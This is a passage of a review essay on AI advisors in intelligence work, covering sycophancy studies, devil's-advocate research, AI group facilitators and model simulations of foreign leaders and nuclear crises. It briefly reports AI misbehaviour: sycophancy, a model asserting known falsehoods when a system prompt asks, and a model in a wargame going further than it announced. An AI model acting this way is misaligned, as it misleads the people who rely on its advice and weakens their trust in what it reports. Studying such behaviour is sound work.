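A hidden change in confidence can matter a great deal in intelligence work, because an estimate conveys confidence as well as a conclusion. An analyst who lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 10% to 4% still doesn't expect war, but the estimate is now below a 5% threshold for calling up the reserves.

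Seven of the tasks had a correct answer. The ordinary chat reduced people's errors on these by 0.12 standard deviations and increased their certainty by 0.14. The more sycophantic chat increased certainty at least as much, but its effect on errors was smaller in both main analyses and indistinguishable from zero in one of them. Its users may therefore have become more confident without becoming much more accurate.

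#### What people expected of others

Conlon and Schwardmann also paid participants for correctly guessing how others had chosen. People who leaned towards a high answer expected more of the others to choose high, by about 0.55 standard deviations. This is partly reasonable, since one's own reaction is some evidence of how similar people will react. But it could also reflect an assumption that others think as they do, and it is the closest thing to mirror-imaging in these experiments. The ordinary chat narrowed the difference by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the analysis. The more sycophantic chat had no clear effect.

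The others were fellow American volunteers, who are much easier to imagine than a foreign president. Four of the tasks were strategic, so the best choice depended on what another player did. The moderating effect in these four was about as large as in the other tasks, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

#### What the experts predicted

Before publishing, the researchers described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85% correctly predicted that the AI would be sycophantic, but 82% also predicted that it would push people further towards their leanings. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chat would moderate people's choices and that sycophancy would work against this.

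A sycophantic advisor may still give its user useful information. The experts overlooked this when they made the same natural inference as the military writers who warn that a sycophantic assistant will strengthen a commander's biases.

### What each experiment compared

The studies look contradictory only if one ignores what each of them compared.

| Experiment | AI advice compared with | Outcome | Result |
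|---|---|---|---|
| Number rule | Randomly chosen examples | Finding the rule, and confidence | Fewer people found it, and confidence rose |
| Personal conflicts | An AI that disapproved | Feeling in the right, and willingness to make amends | People felt more in the right and were less willing |
| Thirty decisions | No AI | Final choice relative to the leaning | People moved away from their leanings |

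An ordinary chatbot can be better than no advice but still worse than a good advisor. The experiment on personal conflicts does not address whether a chatbot is better than no advice, and the study of thirty decisions did not include an impartial advisor. In both, more sycophancy pushed people towards their own side.

The outcomes also differ. A participant deciding how much to save has little pride at stake, whereas someone describing a quarrel is defending their own conduct. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

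Control over the evidence may matter most. In the number puzzle, participants learned about the rule only from the sequences the chatbot chose to show them. In the thirty decisions, participants had read a full description of the problem and passed a short test on it before the chat began, so the chatbot could add arguments but not hide facts. This explanation is tentative because no experiment has varied this factor alone, but it fits the arithmetic of the October 1973 example, in which all the damage came from a sign the user never saw.

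The findings on what users want also seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic AI, but the participants in the thirty decisions rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Both findings can be true if people prefer approval to criticism but tire of more approval than ordinary models already give. In that case, commercial pressure would keep sycophancy near its present level.

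### Newer models

Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether their two models were typical by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the stronger version. Sycophancy showed no clear trend among models released since 2024.

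Developers' own reports on models released since that comparison give a less complete picture. In the system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but added a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. If that phrase has its usual meaning, a model can apparently become less sycophantic and more discouraging at the same time.

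Newer models are not always more honest, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. If it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever sets the model up) that tells it to assert something it knows to be false. This is a different fault from agreeing with the user, and it lets whoever writes a model's instructions dictate its conclusions more easily.

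According to the same card, when Mythos 5.1 was asked factual questions and couldn't look anything up, it declined less often than its predecessor and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A user who relies on "I don't know" as a warning will therefore see it less often.

These results come from different tests, so they cannot be compared directly. They are also weak evidence of how a particular model will respond to an officer who has just explained why the enemy will not attack.

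### Secret files and shared judgments

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and most formed their opinions within minutes. Intelligence analysts work for months on secret and ambiguous material and then have to agree on a text. Some of these differences should make AI advice more useful to analysts, and others should make it more dangerous.

Experienced analysts already know the arguments for the consensus view, so when a model lists arguments on both sides, most of the new ones will be for the other side. Familiarity with AI also does not seem to make people easier to sway toward what they already believe. In the thirty decisions, participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than those who used it less.

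AI advice would do less to moderate a user's beliefs when the subject is secret. The models in that experiment could draw on a great deal of public knowledge about investing, taxes and games. A model advising on a secret matter cannot bring up reports that its user has left out, but it can still agree with the user's conclusion, so it would be just as sycophantic.

The effect also depends heavily on whether the user has read the files. An analyst who has read 400 reports before consulting the model is in roughly the position of someone making one of the thirty decisions. A minister who asks the model to summarise those reports depends on its selection, like a participant in the number puzzle. The same model, equally sycophantic with both, could therefore make the analyst more open-minded and the minister more stubborn.

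Analysts' commitments are stronger, too. By October 1973 the people writing the CIA's bulletin had been saying for months that war was unlikely, and changing their view would have meant admitting a mistake in front of colleagues. This is closer to defending one's conduct in a quarrel than to choosing a savings rate. A politician whose coalition depends on a quiet border has even more at stake. Analysts also return to the same question repeatedly. Participants in the thirty-decision experiment had a new subject each time, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model agrees with someone about the same adversary every morning for a year. The simulation by Chandra and colleagues suggests that small distortions could accumulate.

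Even the moderating effect has a drawback, because it also applies to people who are right. Colonel Davies was convinced in the spring of 1973 that war was coming, and an ordinary chatbot might have made him slightly less certain. In a hypothetical group, nine analysts put the chance of attack at 5% and a tenth puts it at 60%. If separate chats close a fifth of the gap, with each side moving equally, the nine rise to 10.5% and the dissenter falls to 54.5%. The group's average rises from 10.5% to 14.9%, which is an improvement if an attack is coming. But its one clear warning is now weaker, and a group that considers how strongly people hold their views may notice the dissent less.

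Groups can also count one piece of advice several times. Suppose five analysts each put the odds of war at 1 to 9. Each asks the same model about Egypt, mentions doubting that there will be a war, and gets a reassuring answer. If such an answer justifies halving the odds, the correct result is 1 to 18, or about 5%. But if the analysts meet and treat the five answers as independent, they will halve the odds five times and arrive at 1 to 288, or about 0.3%, even though none of them has learned anything the others didn't already know.

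## Does assigned dissent improve judgment?

When five analysts have all heard the same reassurance, they need someone to disagree with them, and a manager can tell one of them, or an AI model, to argue the other side. Researchers have tested human devil's advocates since the 1970s. In many experiments, groups made better decisions with an advocate, but in others an advocate was much less effective than a person who sincerely disagreed. Nearly all of this research studies speakers who argue against a group's favourite option rather than speakers who reason as an adversary would, so it is more relevant to groupthink than to mirror-imaging.

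### The same words from a believer and from an advocate

The intelligence managers who complained in 1974 that role-playing was artificial were relying only on experience. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, later tested the idea in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They read about a personal injury case and chose how much compensation the victim should get for pain and suffering. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that people would favour a low figure, and everyone chose less than $150,000. The computer showed each participant arguments that supposedly came from the other three, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant. The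 third, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a believer produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced an advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position than those who had faced a believer. Psychologists call this bolstering, which means responding to a challenge by building up the case for what you already think.

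*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate fails because listeners don't know what the advocate really thinks. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter, an accomplice who typed the same script every time. In one condition the accomplice posed as an authentic dissenter. In the other three the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and participants knew either nothing about the accomplice's own view, that it matched the majority's, or that it matched the script.

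Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter proposed more solutions, and better ones, than those who had faced an advocate. Results did not differ among the three advocates, even though one was known to believe the position they argued and another was known to believe the opposite. The advocate who believed the position differed from the authentic dissenter only in having been asked by the experimenter to argue it.

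An AI advisor might argue the adversary's case on request and then honestly add that it finds the case persuasive. If listeners react to the fact that the argument was assigned, this endorsement may not help. Nemeth suggests that role-players show no courage, and that people see little point in arguing with someone whose mind they cannot change.

The experiments do not rule out a more favourable view of advocates. The bolstering result compares an advocate with a believer, so it does not show that an advocate is worse than no dissent. Neither problem had a correct answer, and a longer list of solutions does not guarantee a better choice. A live advocate would also reply to what participants said, which the script could not do.

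### Experiments in which advocates helped

Management researchers used a more demanding procedure. Typically, half of a group wrote down a recommendation and the assumptions behind it. The other half criticised both in writing, and the first half had to revise the recommendation until everyone could accept it. In a related technique, dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to propose a rival recommendation based on opposite assumptions.

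*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared both techniques with ordinary consensus-seeking among fast-rising middle managers. Groups using either technique made better decisions than the consensus groups. In an earlier experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and James Ragan, business students also did better with structured conflict, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together.

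Other experiments compared the techniques with advice from a single expert. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, conclude from earlier research that both techniques improved on such advice. Researchers disagreed about which technique was better, so Schwenk (1989) pooled the studies in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*. Schwenk's second meta-analysis, a year later, found that devil's advocacy produced better results than expert advice alone. An AI advisor that gives only its own estimate is in much the same position as that expert, so these results are a reason to attach a critique to the estimate.

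Much of the apparent conflict between studies of devil's advocates comes from what they compare. Suppose a group's decision scores 50 when it seeks consensus, 60 with a devil's advocate and 70 with an authentic dissenter. A researcher who compares the advocate with consensus will report that advocates work, while one who compares the advocate with the authentic dissenter will report that advocates are a poor substitute. Some of the conflict also comes from what the researchers measured. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, while the management researchers had raters score the quality of a plan.

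The procedures also differed. A group that must answer a written critique will spend more effort on it than people who read a few comments on a screen. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out that the benefits of devil's advocacy may therefore come from the structure it gives a discussion, not from the dissent.

Nemeth allows one exception. Schlitz's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* quotes her on Finchwood Capital, an investment firm whose staff choose a stock, then spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and have to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, because the writers start to recognise the drawbacks themselves. If she is right, having an AI model write the memo would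 deprive the staff of that benefit.

### Groups that already disagree

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, a psychologist at Göttingen, and his colleagues studied real disagreement using "hidden profile" problems. Each problem has a correct answer that the group can find by pooling its information, but each member's share alone points to a wrong one. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when each holds a few reports that look harmless on their own.

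Groups struggle with hidden profiles, problems in which the information needed to identify the best option is divided among the members. In the original experiment, which Garold Stasser and William Titus published in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when each member had only part of it. People mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and they mention facts that support their own preference more often than facts that contradict it.

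Disagreement didn't help the groups Stasser and Titus studied, though they had expected it to. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference succeeded 24% of the time, and groups split between two wrong preferences succeeded 12% of the time. In 2002 Brodbeck and colleagues got a more encouraging result with three-person groups choosing among three options. None of the unanimous groups found the answer, compared with 5% of those split two to one and 50% of those in which everyone disagreed. But if three people prefer three different options, one of them must already be right, so these groups may have succeeded because that person persuaded the others.

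Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore added a fourth option, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. They gave 135 groups this problem, a choice among job candidates. Groups that began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Those that began with different wrong preferences did significantly better, and those in which one member favoured the right candidate did better still. A lone dissenter helped as much as complete disagreement. Dissent helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the problem more intensively, and groups with dissent were also somewhat less biased in the facts they raised.

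Even a dissenter who is wrong can help a group find the truth. In October 1973, for example, an analyst who wrongly believed that Egypt was planning only an air raid might have prompted colleagues to recheck the evidence on Egypt's bridging equipment.

Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues compared real disagreement with assigned dissent in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option and in others members were split, and some groups of each type used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they preferred, partly because it made them less confident.

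Genuine disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups with both were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action. An advocate may give members who already have doubts an opening to explain them. But a manager most needs an advocate when nobody disagrees, and the evidence is weaker for that case. The most favourable result comes from *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment in which teams with a devil's advocate made better choices than teams that discussed the problem freely. The teams with an advocate also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out, and the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

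### Evidence from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have taught devil's advocacy and other structured analytic techniques for decades but have seldom checked whether they work. Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of the RAND Corporation reported in 2016 that the agencies had no systematic way of evaluating the techniques. In their small pilot review, intelligence publications that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications than those that did not.

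Covering more outcomes is useful, since the bulletin of 6 October 1973 considered very few. But a paper can list six outcomes and still give most weight to the wrong one, and the RAND review did not test whether the judgments were more accurate. The analysts also chose when to use a technique, and they may have done so mostly for long papers on open questions, which would have covered more outcomes anyway.

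Stephen Coulthart's 2017 systematic review covered research on 12 core techniques. He found that conflict between points of view tended to improve analysis, which favours devil's advocacy. He also found that meeting face to face tended to reduce creativity, and that weighing evidence seemed more useful than searching for evidence against a hypothesis. The last finding counts against part of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the technique that Woolley and McConnell want their Chief Skeptic to use.

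Coulthart had to rely heavily on experiments from outside the intelligence field, including the management research on devil's advocacy, so his review does not independently confirm that research. Students choosing a business strategy in those experiments have a few pages of reliable facts and an hour or two, while intelligence analysts have thousands of reports, some of which an adversary may have planted.

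Experiments with working analysts are rare. In a 2018 study, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami trained half of 50 analysts in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and gave all of them the same problem. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the rest. This result shows why a technique's popularity with agencies is poor evidence that it works, though it does not count directly against devil's advocates.

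### The first AI devil's advocates

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often argue badly for a position they do not hold, so an AI model could be a more persuasive advocate than a person. But Nemeth's sincere dissenters and assigned advocates used exactly the same words, so better arguments alone would not close the gap she found between them.

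In an early trial in 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and three colleagues asked groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and gave them an AI system's recommendation. A language model then played devil's advocate, either against that recommendation or against the group's majority view. The researchers found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups accept good advice and reject bad advice. An organisation that already relies on one AI system might therefore benefit from using another to criticise it.

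Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied groups with unequal power. They put 48 Koreans in 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Background notes steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. Each group chatted online about two decisions, whom to promote and which contractor to hire, once without AI and once with GPT-4o, which questioned the majority's view after every eight messages.

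With the AI, people's average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and juniors' average rose from 4.08 to 4.96. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished for it, rose from 5.38 to 5.65, but this change was not statistically significant. The tasks had no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the decisions improved.

A group's satisfaction with its debate can even be a warning sign. The historian James Thomson, who served in the government during the Vietnam War, wrote in 1968 that officials encouraged George Ball, an under secretary of state who opposed escalation, to act as the in-house devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to give his view. Ball could feel that he had fought for his view, and the others could feel that they had given it a fair hearing, but the escalation continued. A group that hears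 an AI's objections before every decision could become similarly satisfied.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial by some of the same researchers, with 96 people in 24 groups. Judging by the juniors' average scores, the trial probably includes the original 12 groups, so it is probably not an independent confirmation. It added a version in which the junior could privately send an objection to the AI, which rephrased it and posted it as its own, mixed in with objections it had generated. This is close to an AI advisor presenting a junior analyst's doubts without revealing whose they are.

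Having the AI relay the juniors' objections backfired. The juniors' average psychological safety was 4.25 without AI, 4.08 when the AI made only its own objections, and 3.17 when it also relayed theirs. Their satisfaction with the outcome was 5.08 with only the AI's own objections and 3.25 with the relay. The seniors often ignored the AI's messages, so a junior whose idea was in one of them had to watch the group pass over it. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on.

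Only 12 juniors used the relay, and they risked a small bonus rather than their careers. In an organisation that punishes dissent severely, an anonymous channel might still be better than silence. But the AI's objections made juniors feel less alone without giving them much more influence. About 80% of the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference whether or not the AI took part.

### A trial with a correct answer

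The best evidence that AI can improve a group's decisions comes from a trial in which the researchers could check the answers. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose one of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, four out of ten against three out of ten for each rival. The task was a hidden profile, in which no member starts with all the information. Everyone saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others could not. Before the discussion, each member's information favoured a different candidate.

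A third of the groups worked without AI. In another third, each member had a private AI facilitator, and in the rest, one facilitator addressed the whole group. The facilitator had no access to the ratings. After new messages, one model scored three actions from 0 to 100 on how helpful they would be at that moment: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, a second model wrote the message. As devil's advocate, it named the group's current favourite and argued for a rival in fewer than 75 words.

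Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of facilitator. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with a facilitator (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the true effect could be modest or very large.

The groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Private facilitators did not significantly increase this number, but groups that had them spent less time repeating what everyone already knew. Both kinds of facilitator led to nearly 60% more messages of agreement.

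That last result matters because the study counted a group as successful only if its vote was unanimous. Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous vote, for any candidate, were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators and 4.75 times as high with a shared one. Those ratios correspond to 23 unanimous groups without AI, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one, which gives the following breakdown:

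| Condition | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split | Share of unanimous votes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 | 8 | 23 | 65% |
| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 | 68% |

The facilitators mostly turned split votes into unanimous ones. The additional unanimous votes were usually correct, which helped participants, who earned a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate. But a unanimous vote was hardly more reliable than before. In some of the split groups, two members may already have been right, and the AI may only have helped win over the third. An intelligence chief would want to know that a third analyst disagreed, and might read more certainty into a unanimous vote than the evidence justified.

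The study also cannot isolate the effect of devil's advocacy. Almost everyone with a facilitator saw a summary, while 56% of those with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's advocate message. The task comes down to counting ratings, so the running tally in a summary could be the most useful part of the facilitation.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI facilitator that had no devil's advocate role. In the study, 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. The AI encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of pros and cons. People shared more information, but their decisions did not improve significantly, and they did no better with a human facilitator.

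The devil's advocate may not explain why the two studies' results differed, because the studies also used different models, group sizes and rules for when the AI spoke. Most importantly, every member of Alsobay and colleagues' groups had information that favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring task, members' information favoured three different candidates, and one member's favoured the right one. Schulz-Hardt's results suggest that such groups are the most likely to succeed even without a devil's advocate. Analysts who share a mistaken view are more like the groups choosing a city, and no trial has yet shown that an AI devil's advocate can correct that kind of mistake.

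### How listeners take an AI's dissent

Nemeth's results raise the question of whether people hear an AI's objection as authentic dissent, an assigned performance, or something else. In the trials with seniors and juniors, every AI message carried a label identifying its source, and some seniors dismissed the messages for that reason alone. One told Lee and colleagues, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Several participants said they might have paid more attention if they had thought a person was speaking.

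The seniors also noticed that the AI had no position of its own. It opposed whatever the majority favoured, so its arguments shifted with the discussion, and some people found it merely contrary. Listeners might react to a human devil's advocate the same way. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, suggest that powerful members may rebut the AI to reinforce their own position. That would be the kind of bolstering Nemeth found, but the trial did not measure it.

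The juniors saw the AI as more like an ally. One said it was a relief not to be the only one who stood out. Nemeth told Schlitz that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to disagree, even if the challenger is wrong. An AI may have this effect even if nobody thinks it means what it says.

A label can lower people's trust in advice without reducing its influence, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But the participants read the advice by themselves, and the result may not hold for a senior in a meeting, who has colleagues to agree with. People may also misjudge their own reactions, so a senior who says they ignored the AI may still have been influenced by it.

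The facilitator in the hiring task avoided part of the problem because it was instructed to sound natural and not to reveal which kind of intervention it was making. Participants knew they were dealing with an AI but not when it was playing devil's advocate. Hiding the role may have made its objections more effective, but it conflicts with the principle that an advisor should be open about playing a role. A designer may therefore have to give up some influence to keep the advisor honest.

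None of these trials compared an AI told to object with one that objected because its own estimate differed from the group's. Nemeth's explanations suggest different results for that comparison. If listeners respond to a dissenter's courage, an AI's sincere disagreement will do no better than assigned dissent, because the AI risks nothing by disagreeing. If they respond to the chance of changing the dissenter's mind, an AI that sincerely disagreed, and revised its estimate when given a good reason, could have much of the effect of an authentic human dissenter.

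## Can an AI model represent an adversary accurately?

A dissenter who is wrong can still help a group, but an AI red team that misrepresents the adversary can do harm. If it portrays Sadat as someone who would never start a war he could not win, the analysts will become more confident in their draft because they believe they have considered it from Egypt's side.

### The CIA's virtual leaders

The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a chatbot that lets CIA analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency developed it over the two years to January 2025. It helps analysts profile leaders from secret and public information and predict their behaviour. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the CIA had put it into use. The report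 does not mention which model the chatbot runs on or how often the virtual leaders' choices match those of the real ones.

The CIA also built Osiris, a more general assistant that summarises documents and answers questions about them. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it on unclassified and commercially available data. Mulchandani would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks. The source of the data matters for a virtual leader, because one based only on speeches and news articles will mostly repeat what the real leader wants the public to hear.

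If the CIA has tested its virtual leaders, the results are probably secret, and there is little public research to use instead. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened nearly 80,000 records of research published since 2018, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. Seven of them used games such as Diplomacy as a stand-in for real foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments and their suppliers may have classified evaluations.

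Without test results, an analyst is likely to judge a virtual president by how much it sounds like the real one. Models are good at this kind of imitation. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025), models with access to the past tweets of members of Congress wrote new ones that were largely indistinguishable from real ones. But a politician who publishes thousands of tweets makes very few decisions about war, and the reasons for them usually stay private. A model could reproduce Sadat's phrases and grievances perfectly and still be wrong about whether he would cross the Suez Canal. He had threatened war for two years without starting one, so an analyst who relied on a good imitation of his speeches would have expected the attack many times too early.

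### What a model may be imitating instead

A model, like an analyst, has gaps in its knowledge of a foreign leader. It can fill them with the leader's reputation in its training text, much of which outsiders wrote, and this tends to make the imitation too typical. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with models that imitated them, and found that conservatism was more strongly correlated with opposition to price regulation in the models' answers than in the people's. On questions of fairness, the models' answers were close to the human average but varied less. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, studied the policy choices of more than 3,000 adults in Chile, France and Brazil, and found that models could recover the main political divisions but not the breadth of what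 people wanted.

A leader simulated in this way would be a consistent hardliner or a consistent pragmatist, but Sadat was neither. He expelled his Soviet advisors in 1972, and the next year he went to war protected by Soviet missiles.

A model's trained habits can also make its portrayal inaccurate, because a role may not override them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to play poker in a "tight-aggressive" style barely changed how it played. Its adherence score was 55.5% with the instruction and 53.1% without. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that models playing individual members leaned towards the centre-left.

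Habits of this kind are easy to miss when the role calls for the same behavior. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared the decisions models made as characters in simulated stories with those they made without a character. The models mostly stayed in character, but largely because the character called for what they would have done anyway. The role did change some decisions, though the models' defaults limited how much. To find out whether a virtual leader's decisions reflect the role or just the model's defaults, an analyst has to look at cases where the two should differ.

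The third source is the user. Suppose an officer writes, "You are Sadat. You know your army cannot defeat Israel. What will you do?" The officer has attributed an American assessment to Sadat, and a sycophantic model will return it as Sadat's own opinion. This mirror-imaging is harder to notice than ordinary flattery because the agreement seems to come from the enemy. Another officer could write, "You will lose power unless you risk a war," and get the opposite answer, and neither officer would have learned which belief Sadat held.

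### Models that advise or play states

In an early wargame summarised by Stanford HAI (2024), models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 played the eight "nation agents" in each simulation. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. The most escalatory was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that they found the models more aggressive than the experts and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents. That inability would make a model unsuitable for a red team, but the models tested are now long out of date.

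Later experiments cover more countries and questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76 crisis scenarios in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Within each scenario, it changed only the state that the model was advising. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of responses when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States.

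These differences could reflect real policy, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, or they could be stereotypes. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the responses with, and they say their design cannot determine which explanation is right. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. That promise is public, but an analyst would want to know whether China's leaders would keep it in a crisis.

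An earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers ranked the countries differently. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on crises that mostly did not involve nuclear weapons. Those models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, and CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* adds France to the more escalatory group. The United States was thus among the more escalatory countries in this benchmark, although it was the most restrained in the later test. The two tests used different questions, so their results may not conflict, but how escalatory a country appears in such tests clearly depends on more than which country it is.

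A model's portrayal of an adversary can also vary by chance. In the nuclear benchmark, each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If two analysts asked the same virtual leader the same question, one could get a nuclear threat and the other a non-nuclear response.

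The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had nine models advise a fictional nuclear power, Alpha, on the last move of a contest with Beta, which could not retaliate. In one version, Alpha was going to win anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs when the prompt was in English, but in none when it was in Japanese. With the prompt kept in English, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. It was more likely to bring up moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned when it reasoned in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

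The experiment cannot show whether a virtual leader should reason in the real leader's language, because Alpha has no real leader to compare with. Using that language could make the imitation more faithful, or it could just bring in a different set of associations.

### Comparisons with people

A comparison with human players seems closer to a test of accuracy. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with MBA students at American universities who had played governments and other organisations in four exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East. The models received the same briefings and menus of three to six actions as the students. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the exercises that had a second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33% in that round.

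A player choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the models did about as well as chance. Even perfect agreement would be hard to interpret, because American students playing China may assume that Chinese leaders think like Americans, and a model that matched the students would reproduce that mistake.

All six models justified their choices mainly by appealing to stability, coordination and lower risk, with little adversarial reasoning. Models show the opposite tendency in other settings, so trained caution is probably not a sufficient explanation. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but they chose none in 329 turns. The Soviet Union ended the 1962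 crisis by withdrawing its missiles from Cuba, a decision these models might never have made in Khrushchev's place. A model's default therefore seems to depend on the setting, and an analyst cannot correct for it by assuming that every simulated leader is a little too peaceful.

### Tests with a right answer

Payne's games also tested accuracy, because each model had to forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Payne scored moves on a scale that reached 450 at the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 at all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These averages mean little without a comparison to a simple rule such as "the opponent will repeat its last move", which might also produce modest errors.

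The mistakes are more informative. In nuclear confrontations, Claude often went further than it had announced, and in its private reasoning it presented this as strategy. GPT-5.2, which usually did what it announced, attributed Claude's behaviour to "poor self-calibration", as though Claude had meant to keep its word and failed. Payne calls this projection, and it is the same error as mirror-imaging. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be. However, the opponents were other AI models, and a model that can predict another model may not be able to predict a human leader.

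The most direct public test is *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It gave models the text of draft United Nations Security Council resolutions, told them to vote as a particular country's representative, and compared their answers with the recorded votes.

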